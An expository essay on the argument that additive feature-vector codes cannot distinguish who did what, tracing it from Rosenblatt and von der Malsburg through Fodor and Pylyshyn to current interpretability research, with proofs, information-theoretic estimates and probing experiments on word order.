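# What the permutation-invariance argument against additive feature codes establishes

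## Feature vectors, sums and the problem of who did what

The permutation-invariance argument is an objection to a common account of how neural networks represent information. On that account, the numbers inside a network form a vector that is the sum of simpler vectors, one for each concept present in the input. But the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three concepts, so they would get the same vector, and no later computation on that vector could recover which animal did the chasing. Theorists of the brain had a version of this argument by 1961. Researchers who study the inside of language models have taken it up again because much of their work treats a network's internal states as sums of concept vectors.

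### Activation vectors and the additive code

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation, which depends on the numbers it receives from other units. An activation vector lists the activations of a group of units in a fixed order. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, defined the states of a network as vectors of this kind, with one component per unit.

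A feature vector is a fixed direction in the space of such vectors that stands for one concept, such as "cat" or "red". An additive code scales some feature vectors and adds them up:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here each v is a feature vector of length one, and its coefficient a shows how strongly the feature is present, or just whether it is present. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, treat this formula as the minimum needed to discuss how networks combine concepts. We can recover a coefficient by taking the inner product of x with its feature vector, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the feature vectors are all at right angles to one another, this gives the coefficient exactly.

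Suppose there are three dimensions, with cat = (1, 0, 0), dog = (0, 1, 0) and chase = (0, 0, 1). A sentence containing all three concepts at weight 1 has the vector (1, 1, 1), whose inner product with each feature is 1. We then add a fourth feature, bird = (2/3, −2/3, 1/3). In three dimensions it cannot be perpendicular to all three existing features, so its inner product with (1, 1, 1) is 1/3 even though the sentence mentions no bird. A rule that counts a feature as present when its inner product is above 1/2 still gives the right answer here. If the sentence also mentions a bird, however, its vector becomes (5/3, 1/3, 4/3). The inner product with dog falls to 1/3, so the rule wrongly counts dog as absent.

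Interpretability researchers use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions in this way. It works much better in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by roughly 1/√n, or 0.01 when n is ten thousand, so many features can be nearly orthogonal at once. It also helps if only a few features are active at a time, since each active feature adds a little noise to the readings of the rest. Wattenberg and Viégas assume both conditions, which allow the inner product to recover each coefficient approximately.

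The linear representation hypothesis holds that trained networks do work this way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, credit it with unifying several popular ways of studying networks. One is the additive analogy, in which the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly matches the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Another is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in an activation vector. Sparse autoencoders, which search a large sample of activations for a dictionary of feature vectors, are based on the same hypothesis. In one well-known case, researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a language model, and when they amplified it, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge.

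People often invoke the hypothesis loosely, though, and the loose version is a different claim from the formula. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer one way to make it exact. At the level of concepts, the network's state encodes a set C₁ to Cₙ. At the level of vectors, each concept has its own embedding, and the state is the sum of those embeddings, with no further term for how the concepts are arranged. Someone could accept that many concepts have a direction from which a probe can read them, and still doubt that the sum of those directions is all the vector contains. The Golden Gate Bridge result, for instance, supports the claim about directions but leaves open the claim about the sum, which is the one the permutation argument bears on.

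### Fillers, roles and bindings

One kind of information about arrangement is who did what to whom. In "cats chase dogs", the cats are the agent (the one doing something) and the dogs are the patient (the one it happens to). "Dogs chase cats" swaps the two. In Smolensky's vocabulary, a structure has roles, and each role has a filler. The string "aba", for example, has the filler a in the roles of first and third letter and the filler b in the role of second letter. The information about which filler takes which role is the role assignment, and the two sentences about cats and dogs differ only in this.

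A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same four features as a picture of a red circle and a blue square. Neither picture shows one object acting on another, but they differ in feature binding, that is, in which features belong to the same object. An additive code with one vector per feature gives both pictures the vector red + blue + square + circle. Likewise, it gives both sentences the vector cat + chase + dog, which is (1, 1, 1) with the numbers above.

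The collision depends both on addition and on the assumption that features are role-independent, meaning that "cat" contributes the same vector at the same weight whether the cat is chasing or fleeing. A role-specific feature represents a filler in a particular role, such as "cat as agent", and sums of these features can differ between the two sentences.

It also matters that a single pooled vector must represent an entire sentence, list or scene. A language model, by contrast, keeps a separate vector for each word or piece of a word, so it might hold the order of a sentence across several of them. A readout is anything that extracts an answer from the pooled vector. A linear readout uses only a weighted sum of the coordinates, and a probe is a readout that researchers train to test what a representation contains. If two sentences have exactly the same pooled vector, no readout can tell them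 apart, because every function gives the same output for the same input. Smolensky calls a code "faithful" only if it never merges distinct structures in this way.

### The argument as a problem about brains

The binding problem was illustrated with pictures before it was illustrated with sentences. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell devised the perceptron, an early kind of neural network, and Rosenblatt (1961), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, insisted that it was "first and foremost a brain model" and only incidentally useful to engineers. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg retells Rosenblatt's illustration of the problem in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*. The system has four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere in the visual field, one to a square anywhere in the field, one to any object in the upper half, and one to any object in the lower half.

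To report a square in the upper half, this system would naturally use an output neuron that fires when the "square" and "upper" cells are both active. This works when only one object is displayed. But a triangle above a square activates all four cells, so the output neuron fires when it shouldn't. Rewiring the output can't fix this, because a square above a triangle produces the same pattern of activity.

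Rosenblatt does not seem to have thought that this example ruled out the perceptron. The last part of his book discusses the unity of figures and the recognition of abstract relations, alongside perceptrons with feedback connections and problems for future study. Wattenberg and Viégas also credit him with the speculation that complex relations need a sequence of observations. On that reading, the example shows the limit of one simple design and is a reason to look for a richer one.

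Von der Malsburg (1981) drew a broader lesson in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*. He traced the difficulties of conventional brain theory to a single deficiency, its inability to express relations between active cells, such as their representing parts of the same object. He proposed using timing to express these relations. Correlations in the cells' signals would rapidly switch synapses between conducting and non-conducting states, so that cells responding to the same object could form a group for a fraction of a second. The two pictures of squares and circles would then activate the same set of cells with different timing.

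He later called the underlying problem the "superposition catastrophe", which is easily confused with superposition in the interpretability sense. In interpretability, superposition means having more features than available dimensions. Von der Malsburg's catastrophe is the merging of several objects' features into one undivided whole, and it occurs however many dimensions there are. In the numerical example, cat, dog and chase were exactly orthogonal and every coefficient was recovered perfectly, but the two sentences still had the same vector. Adding dimensions would remove the phantom bird but would not help determine which animal chased which.

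Von der Malsburg granted that all neurons respond to combinations of some sort, but he objected to having a separate cell for every combination, such as "red square", because the number of combinations grows faster than any supply of neurons. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions need thirty cells if each property has its own, but a thousand if each combination does, and real scenes have far more than three kinds of property. He also pointed to experiments in which people with too little viewing time report illusory conjunctions, attaching a feature of one object to another. Such mistakes would be rather surprising if the brain had a cell for every combination. They are what one might expect if binding is an extra step that takes time, though they don't show that the step is synchrony.

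### Fodor and Pylyshyn's sets of active nodes

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn moved the argument from vision to thought and used it to attack connectionism, the research programme that proposed to explain the mind with networks of units. The older, "Classical" view held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols that have parts, as a sentence has words. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist representations amount to collections of active nodes, and that the only relations between nodes in the theory are causal, with activity in one raising or lowering activity in another. The expression "John loves Mary" has "John" as a part, but a node with that expression as its label has no part that means John, because the label is not part of the node.

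In the weakest version of the opposing view, the thought that John loves Mary is just the features John, loves and Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn instead addressed a better version, found in work by Geoffrey Hinton and others, in which the features are role-specific: {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This version can distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", which has different features. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore added a clause. The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally becomes {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}. The thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has the same six features, as do two further thoughts in which John does the hating and Bill the loving. These thoughts can share features because "Mary-patient" doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated.

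A connectionist can avoid this problem by making the features still more specific, so that John has the feature of being the agent of a loving of Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed this move but estimated that it would require about as many primitive features as there are sentences in the language. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, for example, marking each name as agent or patient takes 2,000 features, while marking each name as the agent of each verb toward each other name takes about 100 million. Even the larger set doesn't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that the alternative to this "grotesque explosion of primitives" is to give the features themselves an internal syntax, at which point the connectionist has adopted the Classical theory.

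Fodor and Pylyshyn had another complaint, which is easily confused with the collision of sets. It concerns systematicity, the property of thought by which anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If "John as agent" and "John as patient" are separate primitives, no more alike than either is to "has a handle", nothing explains why a mind that has one should have the other. A defence that only gives every sentence its own vector leaves this unexplained, so the complaint goes beyond what follows from the order-blindness of sums.

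They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where its states represent the world. They accepted that networks could implement a Classical machine, as neurons presumably do if the Classical view is right. But they denied that a theory of cognition could give networks combinatorial representations and still be distinctively connectionist.

Critics objected to that last step. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the case depends on connectionism avoiding structured representation, when connectionists had made many attempts to build it. Smolensky's work began as a response to the same critique of connectionism. He kept addition, and regarded it as a requirement that the order of the terms not affect the sum. He treats a structure as a conjunction of facts of the form "this filler has this role", and since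 "P and Q" means the same as "Q and P", the operation that joins these facts should not depend on their order. The order of the words is encoded within the terms, each of which binds a filler to a role with a tensor product. This seems to answer the collision argument directly, and it also shows how much Fodor and Pylyshyn's verdict depended on treating role-specific features as unstructured labels.

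### The argument as a problem about interpretability

Wattenberg and Viégas give a recent and much more modest version of the argument. They imagine a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck, and observe that a duck vector plus a capybara vector describes both scenes equally well. They are criticizing what they call the "bag of features" model of neural representation. They mention Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks are intrinsically limited, note that it has drawn many replies, and devote most of their survey to mechanisms by which a network could represent relations.

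They worry about the effect on researchers' tools. If a network marks roles in a way that feature-finding algorithms ignore, an algorithm might return several different vectors for one concept, or miss important combinations altogether. The entries in a catalogue of features could then be accurate while the catalogue remained a poor guide to what the network has represented, just as a list of the words in a contract doesn't show who owes money to whom.

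McCoy and colleagues use "cats chase dogs" itself as an example and show that the same problem arises in other domains. In arithmetic, 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4. In logic, "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P", and in computer code joining x to y differs from joining y to x. They note that the sum of concept vectors is one framing of the linear representation hypothesis, and they concede that a separate concept for each pairing, such as "cats as subject", would rescue it. They doubt that language models do this because a model would have to learn an independent representation for every combination of word and position, an objection Fodor and Pylyshyn would have recognised. This objection is about how much a model would have to learn and whether that is plausible. Addition itself doesn't rule out separate concepts, so settling the question takes evidence from real models.

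Zhang and McCoy apply the argument to lists of numbers. A bag containing 2, 1 and 7 is the same bag as one containing 2, 7 and 1, so a network that represented a list as a bag could not reverse it. Yet small networks learn to reverse lists perfectly while passing the whole list through a single vector. Zhang and McCoy infer from this success that the premise about how networks represent things is false, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted the premise and inferred a limit on what networks can explain.

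Von der Malsburg wanted a new account of the neural code, Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to limit connectionism's role in cognitive theory to explaining implementation, and the interpretability researchers want a better description of the networks they already have. Which of these conclusions does the order-blindness of a sum support? Refuting a formula for activation vectors is much less than refuting a theory of the mind, and it doesn't affect a network whose vectors were never that kind of sum.

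## The proof and exactly what it rules out

The order-blindness of a sum is a proposition about vectors, and it takes two lines to prove. Take a structure with n roles, in which concept c₁ fills the first role, c₂ the second, and so on up to cₙ. Suppose the features are role-independent, so that each concept c has just one feature vector v(c) and one weight a(c). The code for the structure is then

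x = a(c₁)v(c₁) + a(c₂)v(c₂) + … + a(cₙ)v(cₙ)

A multiset is a collection in which repetition counts but order doesn't, so {a, a, b} is the same multiset as {a, b, a} but differs from {a, b}. The proposition is that any two structures with the same multiset of concepts have the same code.

The proof is to group the terms by concept. If each concept c occurs m(c) times, then x is the sum of m(c)a(c)v(c) over all concepts. This sum depends only on the counts, which are the same for both structures, so x is the same too.

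With the earlier vectors, cat = (1, 0, 0), dog = (0, 1, 0) and chase = (0, 0, 1), adding up "cats chase dogs" from left to right gives (1, 0, 0), then (1, 0, 1), then (1, 1, 1). "Dogs chase cats" gives (0, 1, 0), then (0, 1, 1), then (1, 1, 1). The running totals differ until the last word is added, and then they are equal. They also end up equal if the words have different weights. For example, if cat has weight 2 and dog has weight ½, both sentences end at (2, ½, 1).

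The proof assumes only that we can add the vectors in any order. It holds whether the features overlap or are orthogonal, and whether a network learned the vectors or a researcher chose them at random. It also holds for an average, which is the sum divided by n.

Smolensky's tensor products offer another way to understand the assumption. A tensor product multiplies every entry of a filler vector by every entry of a role vector. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) describes the bag of words as a "degenerate" code of this kind, with the same role for every filler. If that role's vector is r, then cat ⊗ r + chase ⊗ r + dog ⊗ r equals (cat + chase + dog) ⊗ r, so r factors out and leaves the plain sum.

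### Why a better readout doesn't help

Although the additive code comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the argument also applies to nonlinear readouts, because no readout can separate two structures with the same vector. A deep network with billions of parameters would do no better at separating them than a weighted sum of the coordinates.

This makes the collision worse than the usual failure of a linear readout. Suppose four inputs have the codes (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the task is to tell whether exactly one coordinate is 1. No threshold on a weighted sum gets all four right, but a small nonlinear network can, because the four codes are different. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) had cases like this in mind when they kept the probes simple in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*. They argued that if only a complex classifier can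 extract some information, it is doubtful whether the vector "captured" it in the first place. That question doesn't arise when two codes are identical, because no classifier, however complex, can tell the inputs apart from their codes.

A randomized readout is no exception, because it gives each answer with the same probability for both structures. The corollary requires that the readout receive no other information that differs between the two structures. If it also receives a separate vector for each word, the proposition no longer limits what it can do.

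### How many bits the code loses

Information theory gives the same result in a form that measures the loss. Let S be the structure and M its multiset of concepts. Anyone who knows M can compute x, so x gives them zero further bits of information about S, written I(S; x | M) = 0. Their remaining uncertainty about S is the entropy H(S | M). *Compressing Multisets with Large Alphabets using Bits-Back Coding* (Severo, Townsend and colleagues, 2021) describes this quantity for sequences as the average number of bits needed to put the elements of a multiset in order.

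When n different fillers can take n roles in any arrangement, n! structures share one vector. If all of them are equally likely, the sum loses log₂(n!) bits, which is 1 bit for two fillers, about 2.6 for three and about 9.5 for six. In "cats chase dogs" only the two nouns can trade roles, so the sum loses 1 bit.

Repeated fillers reduce the loss, because swapping identical fillers changes nothing. Severo and colleagues give the number of distinct arrangements as n! divided by the product of the factorials of each filler's count. The letters of "aba" have 3!/2! = 3 arrangements (aab, aba and baa), so the loss is about 1.6 bits, compared with 2.6 bits for three different letters.

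For long lists with a small vocabulary, order can be nearly all the information there is. Varshney and Goyal (2007), in *Benefiting from Disorder*, studied this as a saving, since someone storing a warehouse inventory has no use for the order of the items. They proved that when symbols come from a finite alphabet, the bits needed for the multiset grow at most in proportion to log n, whereas the bits for a sequence of independent symbols grow in proportion to n. A record of a thousand fair coin flips takes 1,000 bits, for example, but by their formula the number of heads has an entropy of only about 6 bits. A code that adds up the flips therefore loses about 994 of the 1,000 bits. (The figure log₂(1000!), about 8,500 bits, would be absurd here, because nearly all the rearrangements swap heads with heads or tails with tails.)

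Varshney and Goyal also showed that a sequence's entropy is the entropy of the multiset plus the entropy of the order, provided that the source produces every ordering of the same symbols with equal probability, as coin flips do. Ordinary language doesn't meet this condition because the words in a sentence are evidence about their order, so log₂(n!) overstates the information lost by discarding order, often by a lot.

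### What the words alone can predict

An additive code can perform above chance on questions about who did what without contradicting the proposition. The code carries no information about roles beyond what the multiset carries, but the multiset may carry a lot when combined with knowledge of the world. For example, given "dog", "bites" and "man" in no particular order, most people would guess that the dog did the biting, and an additive code can support the same guess.

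Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often such guesses are right. They took verbs with their subjects and objects from naturally occurring sentences, removed the grammatical markings, and showed people the verb followed by the two nouns in random order. People picked the doer of the action correctly about 89 per cent of the time in English and 87 per cent in Russian. Fano's inequality implies that, with an error rate of 11 per cent on a two-way choice, the words leave at most about half a bit undetermined on average. The full bit is lost only when both readings are equally plausible.

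Accuracy varied a good deal around the average. People did best when the subject was animate and the object wasn't, as in "guys cooked food", and worst in the reverse case, as in "shops have owners". Pairs of animate nouns were also fairly hard, since "Petrarch meets Laura" is about as plausible as "Laura meets Petrarch". On about 5 per cent of the English items, fewer than half of the answers were right. Prior knowledge can make a readout less accurate than chance on sentences that describe something unusual, which are the ones where a speaker most needs grammar.

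Language models can make the same kind of inference over longer stretches of text. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, passages with the last seven words shuffled. GPT-2 scored all 5,040 possible orders and rated the original most probable 83 per cent of the time. The passages came from a reconstruction of its training data, so memorisation may explain part of this result. In a second experiment, they scrambled the sentences in a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. This cut the accuracy of BERT, a model trained on ordered text, from about 84 per cent to 66 per cent. Accuracy rose to 79 per cent when they first used GPT-2 to put the scrambled words in a likely order.

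That combination of GPT-2 and BERT is a readout of a bag of words, and it does nearly as well as a model given the sentences with their words in order. A high score on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a representation encodes roles.

### Testing with swapped pairs

Better evidence comes from a test in which the words alone don't reveal the answer. Suppose a test contains "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" equally often, and asks of each whether the cats are doing the chasing. The right answers are yes and no. An additive code represents both sentences identically, so a deterministic readout gives the same answer to both and is right on only one. A readout that answers yes at random with probability p is right with probability p on the first sentence and 1 − p on the second, which also averages to one half. Expected accuracy on a test of such pairs therefore cannot exceed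 50 per cent.

More generally, if a test includes k arrangements of the same concepts equally often and each has a different right answer, an additive code can answer at most 1/k of them correctly on average. Zhang and McCoy's networks learned to perfectly reverse lists of six numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 20. Six different numbers have 720 orders, all equally likely in randomly generated data, so a network that stored the numbers without their order would correctly reverse at most one such list in 720 on average.

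The two members of a pair must contain the same concepts. A code with a feature for each word form could tell "a dog chases cats" from "cats chase a dog" because the verb changes from "chases" to "chase". Mahowald and colleagues put verbs into the simple past for this reason.

Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, come close to such a test. They trained a model to restore the order of scrambled Wikipedia sentences, then tested it on two sets of 1,000 artificial sentences. In sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where animacy or agreement shows which noun is the subject, it restored the order 94.8 per cent of the time. In sentences like "Sam beats John", where the words don't favour one arrangement, it did so 50.6 per cent of the time, which is about chance.

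### A word-order test on averaged vectors

An early experiment on sentence vectors shows how easy it is to mistake prior knowledge for stored order. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) represented a sentence by the average of its word vectors. They trained a nonlinear classifier with one hidden layer on examples from 150,000 Wikipedia sentences. The classifier received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and had to decide whether the first word it received came before the second in the sentence. Each sentence supplied one example with the two words in their true order and one with them flipped, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

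The averaged vectors reached 70 per cent, which surprised Adi and colleagues because averaging ignores order. But the result doesn't conflict with the proposition. They had balanced the test by reversing the word pair in the question while keeping the sentence the same. A classifier that has learned that "once" usually comes before "upon" can correctly answer yes to (once, upon) and no to (upon, once) without using the sentence vector. For the 50 per cent ceiling to apply, they would have had to keep the question fixed and rearrange the sentence.

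Their follow-up experiments support this explanation. When they removed the sentence vector and trained the classifier on the two word vectors alone, accuracy fell by only about 3 points. They suggested that those 3 points come from subtler statistics, in which the other words in a sentence are evidence about the order of the two. That evidence would be contained in the multiset, so an average can preserve it. When they shuffled the words of every sentence at random, so that general habits of English no longer predicted the answer, accuracy with averaged vectors dropped to chance.

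For comparison, they trained a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, to reproduce the sentence from its final vector. With its vectors, accuracy was 91 per cent. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed the sentence vector but only slightly when they shuffled the sentences, so these vectors did encode word order.

A classifier could also use the averaged vectors to sort sentences into eight bands of length with 45 to 65 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 20 per cent. The average of many roughly independent vectors tends to have a smaller norm than the average of a few, so the norm is a clue to the number of words. The number of words is also a property of the multiset. An additive code can carry a lot of information that nobody deliberately put there, as long as that information doesn't depend on arrangement.

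Ettinger and colleagues built a test that does control for the words. They generated sentences from a vocabulary of 14 nouns and verbs, in which all the nouns referred to people and any of them could sensibly be the subject or object of the verbs. A classifier then predicted whether a given noun was the agent of a given verb. They checked the test with averaged word vectors, since a score above chance would mean that the words alone gave clues to the answer. The average scored 51.3 per cent on 1,000 test items, which is within sampling error of 50. It scored 97.1 per cent on whether a given noun and verb both occurred in the sentence. Averaging had therefore kept almost all the information about which words were present, but none that the classifier could detect about who did what.

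But a score near 50 per cent on such a test does not prove that a code is additive. Ettinger and colleagues also tested InferSent, a recurrent sentence encoder, and it scored 50.1 per cent on the same question about agents. Its vectors could still be used to tell whether a noun came before a verb with 86.4 per cent accuracy, so they can't have been order-blind sums of word vectors. If a readout reliably beats 50 per cent on properly swapped pairs, however, the code is not a sum of role-independent features, though the score alone isn't enough to identify what kind of code it is.

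### Roles, list order and feature binding

InferSent's two scores also show that losing role information is different from losing order information. "The professor helped the student" and "the student was helped by the professor" have opposite noun orders but the same helper. Ettinger and colleagues included passives and relative clauses in their sentences so that position alone wouldn't identify the agent. Using vectors from another of their encoders, a recurrent network trained to reconstruct sentences from corrupted input, classifiers reached 92.9 per cent accuracy on order but only 63.7 per cent on agents. The vectors may still have contained more role information in a form that a small classifier couldn't extract from 4,000 training examples.

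An additive code can also preserve roles without preserving word order. Russian usually marks the subject and object by changing the form of the noun, and its word order is flexible. Mahowald and colleagues examined 194 Russian clauses and found that these markings determined the roles in 87 per cent of them. If a code has one feature vector for each word form, the sum of the vectors would lose the word order in those clauses but preserve who did what to whom, because each noun's form marks its role.

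Feature binding needs a separate count because a colour can't trade places with a shape. A red square and a blue circle have four features, but these can form only two pairings, not 4! = 24 arrangements, so the additive code loses 1 bit. Three objects with three different colours and three different shapes allow 3! = 6 pairings. If they also have three different sizes, the number of combinations rises to 36 and the loss to about 5.2 bits.

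*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this loss in a way that doesn't depend on addition. It uses two lists to describe a scene. The feature code F records whether each feature is present anywhere in the scene, and the object code O records whether each possible object, such as a red square, is present. The binding information in a representation Z is I(O; Z | F), the information Z gives about O beyond what F already gives. This quantity is zero if Z depends on F alone. The paper also measures it in trained vision models.

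F records which features are present but not how many objects have each one, so it can lose more information than a multiset does. With two colours and two shapes there are four possible objects, and seven scenes contain both colours and both shapes: two with two objects, four with three, and one with all four. All seven have the same feature code, which leaves about 2.8 bits undetermined if they are equally likely. An additive code that adds a feature's vector once for every object that has it can distinguish five of the seven by their feature counts. Only the two scenes with two objects, a red square with a blue circle and a red circle with a blue square, still have the same vector.

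## Why the terms of the sum matter more than the sum

The usual wording of the argument, that a sum has no order, doesn't distinguish reordering the terms from exchanging the fillers. Reordering 1 × cat + 2 × dog as 2 × dog + 1 × cat leaves the sum unchanged. Exchanging the fillers, cat and dog, gives 1 × dog + 2 × cat, which is a different vector because the terms themselves have changed. In the plain sum cat + dog, exchanging the fillers only reorders the terms, so the distinction is easy to miss.

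To keep them apart, let φ(f, r) be the vector that filler f contributes when it takes role r. The code for a structure is then

x = φ(f₁, r₁) + φ(f₂, r₂) + … + φ(fₙ, rₙ)

The proof in the previous section covers the case where φ(f, r) is the same for every role. But a filler's contribution could change in length or direction from one role to another, and the code would still be a sum. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example Ax + By, in which different matrices, A and B, transform the fillers x and y before the addition.

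### When an exchange changes nothing

Suppose there are at least two roles and any filler can take any of them. Then every exchange of fillers leaves the code unchanged if and only if

φ(f, r) = a(f) + b(r)

where a(f) is a vector that depends only on the filler and b(r) is a vector that depends only on the role. Statisticians would say that filler and role do not interact.

For the proof, exchange fillers f and g between roles r and s. The other terms stay as they are, so the code is unchanged exactly when

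φ(f, r) + φ(g, s) = φ(g, r) + φ(f, s)

If φ has the form a(f) + b(r), both sides equal a(f) + a(g) + b(r) + b(s). For the other direction, pick any filler f₀ and any role r₀ as reference points. The equation has to hold for them too, so set g = f₀ and s = r₀ and rearrange:

φ(f, r) = φ(f, r₀) + [φ(f₀, r) − φ(f₀, r₀)]

The first term on the right depends only on the filler and the bracket depends only on the role, so they can serve as a(f) and b(r). In "cats chase dogs" the verb can't trade places with a noun, so the theorem applies to the two nouns and their two roles. The verb adds the same vector to this sentence and to "dogs chase cats".

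Operations researchers know this result as a fact about costs. Suppose a manager assigns n jobs to n workers, one job each, and giving job j to worker i costs cᵢⱼ. Every assignment has the same total cost exactly when cᵢⱼ = uᵢ + vⱼ, a fixed charge for the worker plus a fixed charge for the job. Ćustić and Klinz (2014), in *The constant objective value property for combinatorial optimization problems*, trace this to Berenguer's work on the travelling salesman problem. The same result applies to each coordinate of a vector code. Ćustić and Klinz also prove a version with more than two indices, which covers feature binding. If a scene's vector is a sum with one term per object, then it stays the same under every reshuffling of colours, shapes and sizes among the objects if and only if each object's term is a colour vector plus a shape vector plus a size vector.

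The condition is very restrictive. With ten fillers and ten roles, choosing each coordinate of φ means choosing 100 values, and by Ćustić and Klinz's count the choices without interaction form a space of only 19 dimensions. A φ picked at random would almost certainly have some interaction. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion about vectors for phrases like "a blue bike" and "a red house". Such vectors split into a colour part and an object part only if the difference between two of them never depends on what the phrases share. For roles, the difference between cat and dog as agents would have to equal their difference as patients.

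Averages are enough to find the closest approximation to φ that has no interaction. Its value for filler f and role r is the filler's average over all roles plus the role's average over all fillers, minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of φ(f, r) after subtracting this value. Since the averaged part has the same total under every exchange of fillers between roles, all the information about who did what has to come from the interaction.

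### Why role vectors and position vectors don't help

An obvious remedy for the collision is to add an "agent" vector to the chaser and a "patient" vector to the one being chased. For example, the word vectors can stay cat = (1, 0, 0), dog = (0, 1, 0) and chase = (0, 0, 1), with agent = (3, 1, 0) and patient = (0, 2, 1).

| Term | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | cat + agent = (4, 1, 0) | dog + agent = (3, 2, 0) |
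| Patient | dog + patient = (0, 3, 1) | cat + patient = (1, 2, 1) |
| Verb | chase = (0, 0, 1) | chase = (0, 0, 1) |
| Total | (4, 4, 2) | (4, 4, 2) |

The totals are the same even though all the noun terms differ. The total contains a cat, a dog, an agent and a patient, but nothing that connects either animal to a role. The totals would also match with other numbers, because φ is defined here as a(f) + b(r).

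A sum of features can be the same after two nouns exchange roles, even if each noun has a different vector in each role. A researcher who finds that "cat as agent" and "cat as patient" point in different directions inside a network would still need to check whether moving from agent to patient changes the vector for "dog" by the same difference as the vector for "cat". If that difference is the same for every noun, "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog chased the cat" have the same sum.

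Position vectors fail for the same reason. A common choice uses sines and cosines of the position number, so that with two coordinates the first three positions get (0.84, 0.54), (0.91, −0.42) and (0.14, −0.99). If we add these to the first two coordinates of the word vectors, the three terms for "cats chase dogs" are (1.84, 0.54, 0), (0.91, −0.42, 1) and (0.14, 0.01, 0), and their sum is (2.89, 0.13, 1). For "dogs chase cats" the terms are (0.84, 1.54, 0), (0.91, −0.42, 1) and (1.14, −0.99, 0), with the same sum. The position vectors contribute (1.89, −0.87, 0) to the sum for every three-word sentence. A readout could recover the number of words from that contribution, but not which word came first.

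Position vectors are nevertheless standard in networks that keep track of order. Those networks add the position vectors and then process the result before taking the sum. *COLOR* (2025), for example, describes a model that predicts protein properties from weighted sums over short stretches of the protein's sequence, and acknowledges that such a sum ignores the order of the stretches. The model adds sine and cosine position vectors to the sequence, then passes the result through a convolutional network before summing. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also process words and positions together before any pooling.

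### A nonlinear step before the sum

A single rectified unit can separate the two sentences. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose for each noun it receives a 1 if the noun is "cat" and another 1 if the noun is the agent, adds them and subtracts 1.

Without the rectification, the unit gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the cats in "cats chase dogs" and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for the dogs, a total of 0. In "dogs chase cats", the dogs are agents but not cats and the cats are not agents, so the unit gives 0 for each and the total is again 0. With rectification, the −1 becomes 0, so the total is 1 for "cats chase dogs" and still 0 for "dogs chase cats".

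The rectification has to come before the sum. If the network first adds up the inputs for both nouns, the unit receives one "cat" and one "agent" from either sentence, and gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for both. Rosenblatt's output neuron for a square in the upper half had this fault because it combined "square" with "upper" after each of those cells had pooled the whole visual field. A neuron that made the same combination separately for each object would not have responded wrongly to a triangle above a square.

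Not every nonlinear step helps. Rectifying the terms in the table above would change nothing, because none of their entries is negative. To help, the threshold has to cut off some combinations of filler and role but not others.

If a code has one unit for each filler–role pair, the sum shows which filler has which role. With the units ordered cat-agent, cat-patient, dog-agent, dog-patient, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). A thousand nouns in two roles would need 2,000 units, as many as the role-marked features in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example.

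Multiplication also creates an interaction. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) compared additive and multiplicative formulas on small transformers that had learned to represent scenes of two objects. They fitted each formula to predict a scene's vector from its colours and shapes, then tested it on held-out combinations. The purely additive formula's predictions identified which colours and shapes were present, but not which belonged together. When they added a term for each object that multiplied a colour vector by a shape vector, entry by entry, the predictions identified the objects as well. A formula that multiplied across both objects did better still, so the networks' own code may not be a sum over objects.

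### Detecting an exchange is easier than recovering the assignment

If φ has an interaction, the theorem guarantees that some exchange changes the code, but not that every exchange does. The unit for "cat as agent" separates "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", but on its own it gives 0 for both "dogs chase birds" and "birds chase dogs".

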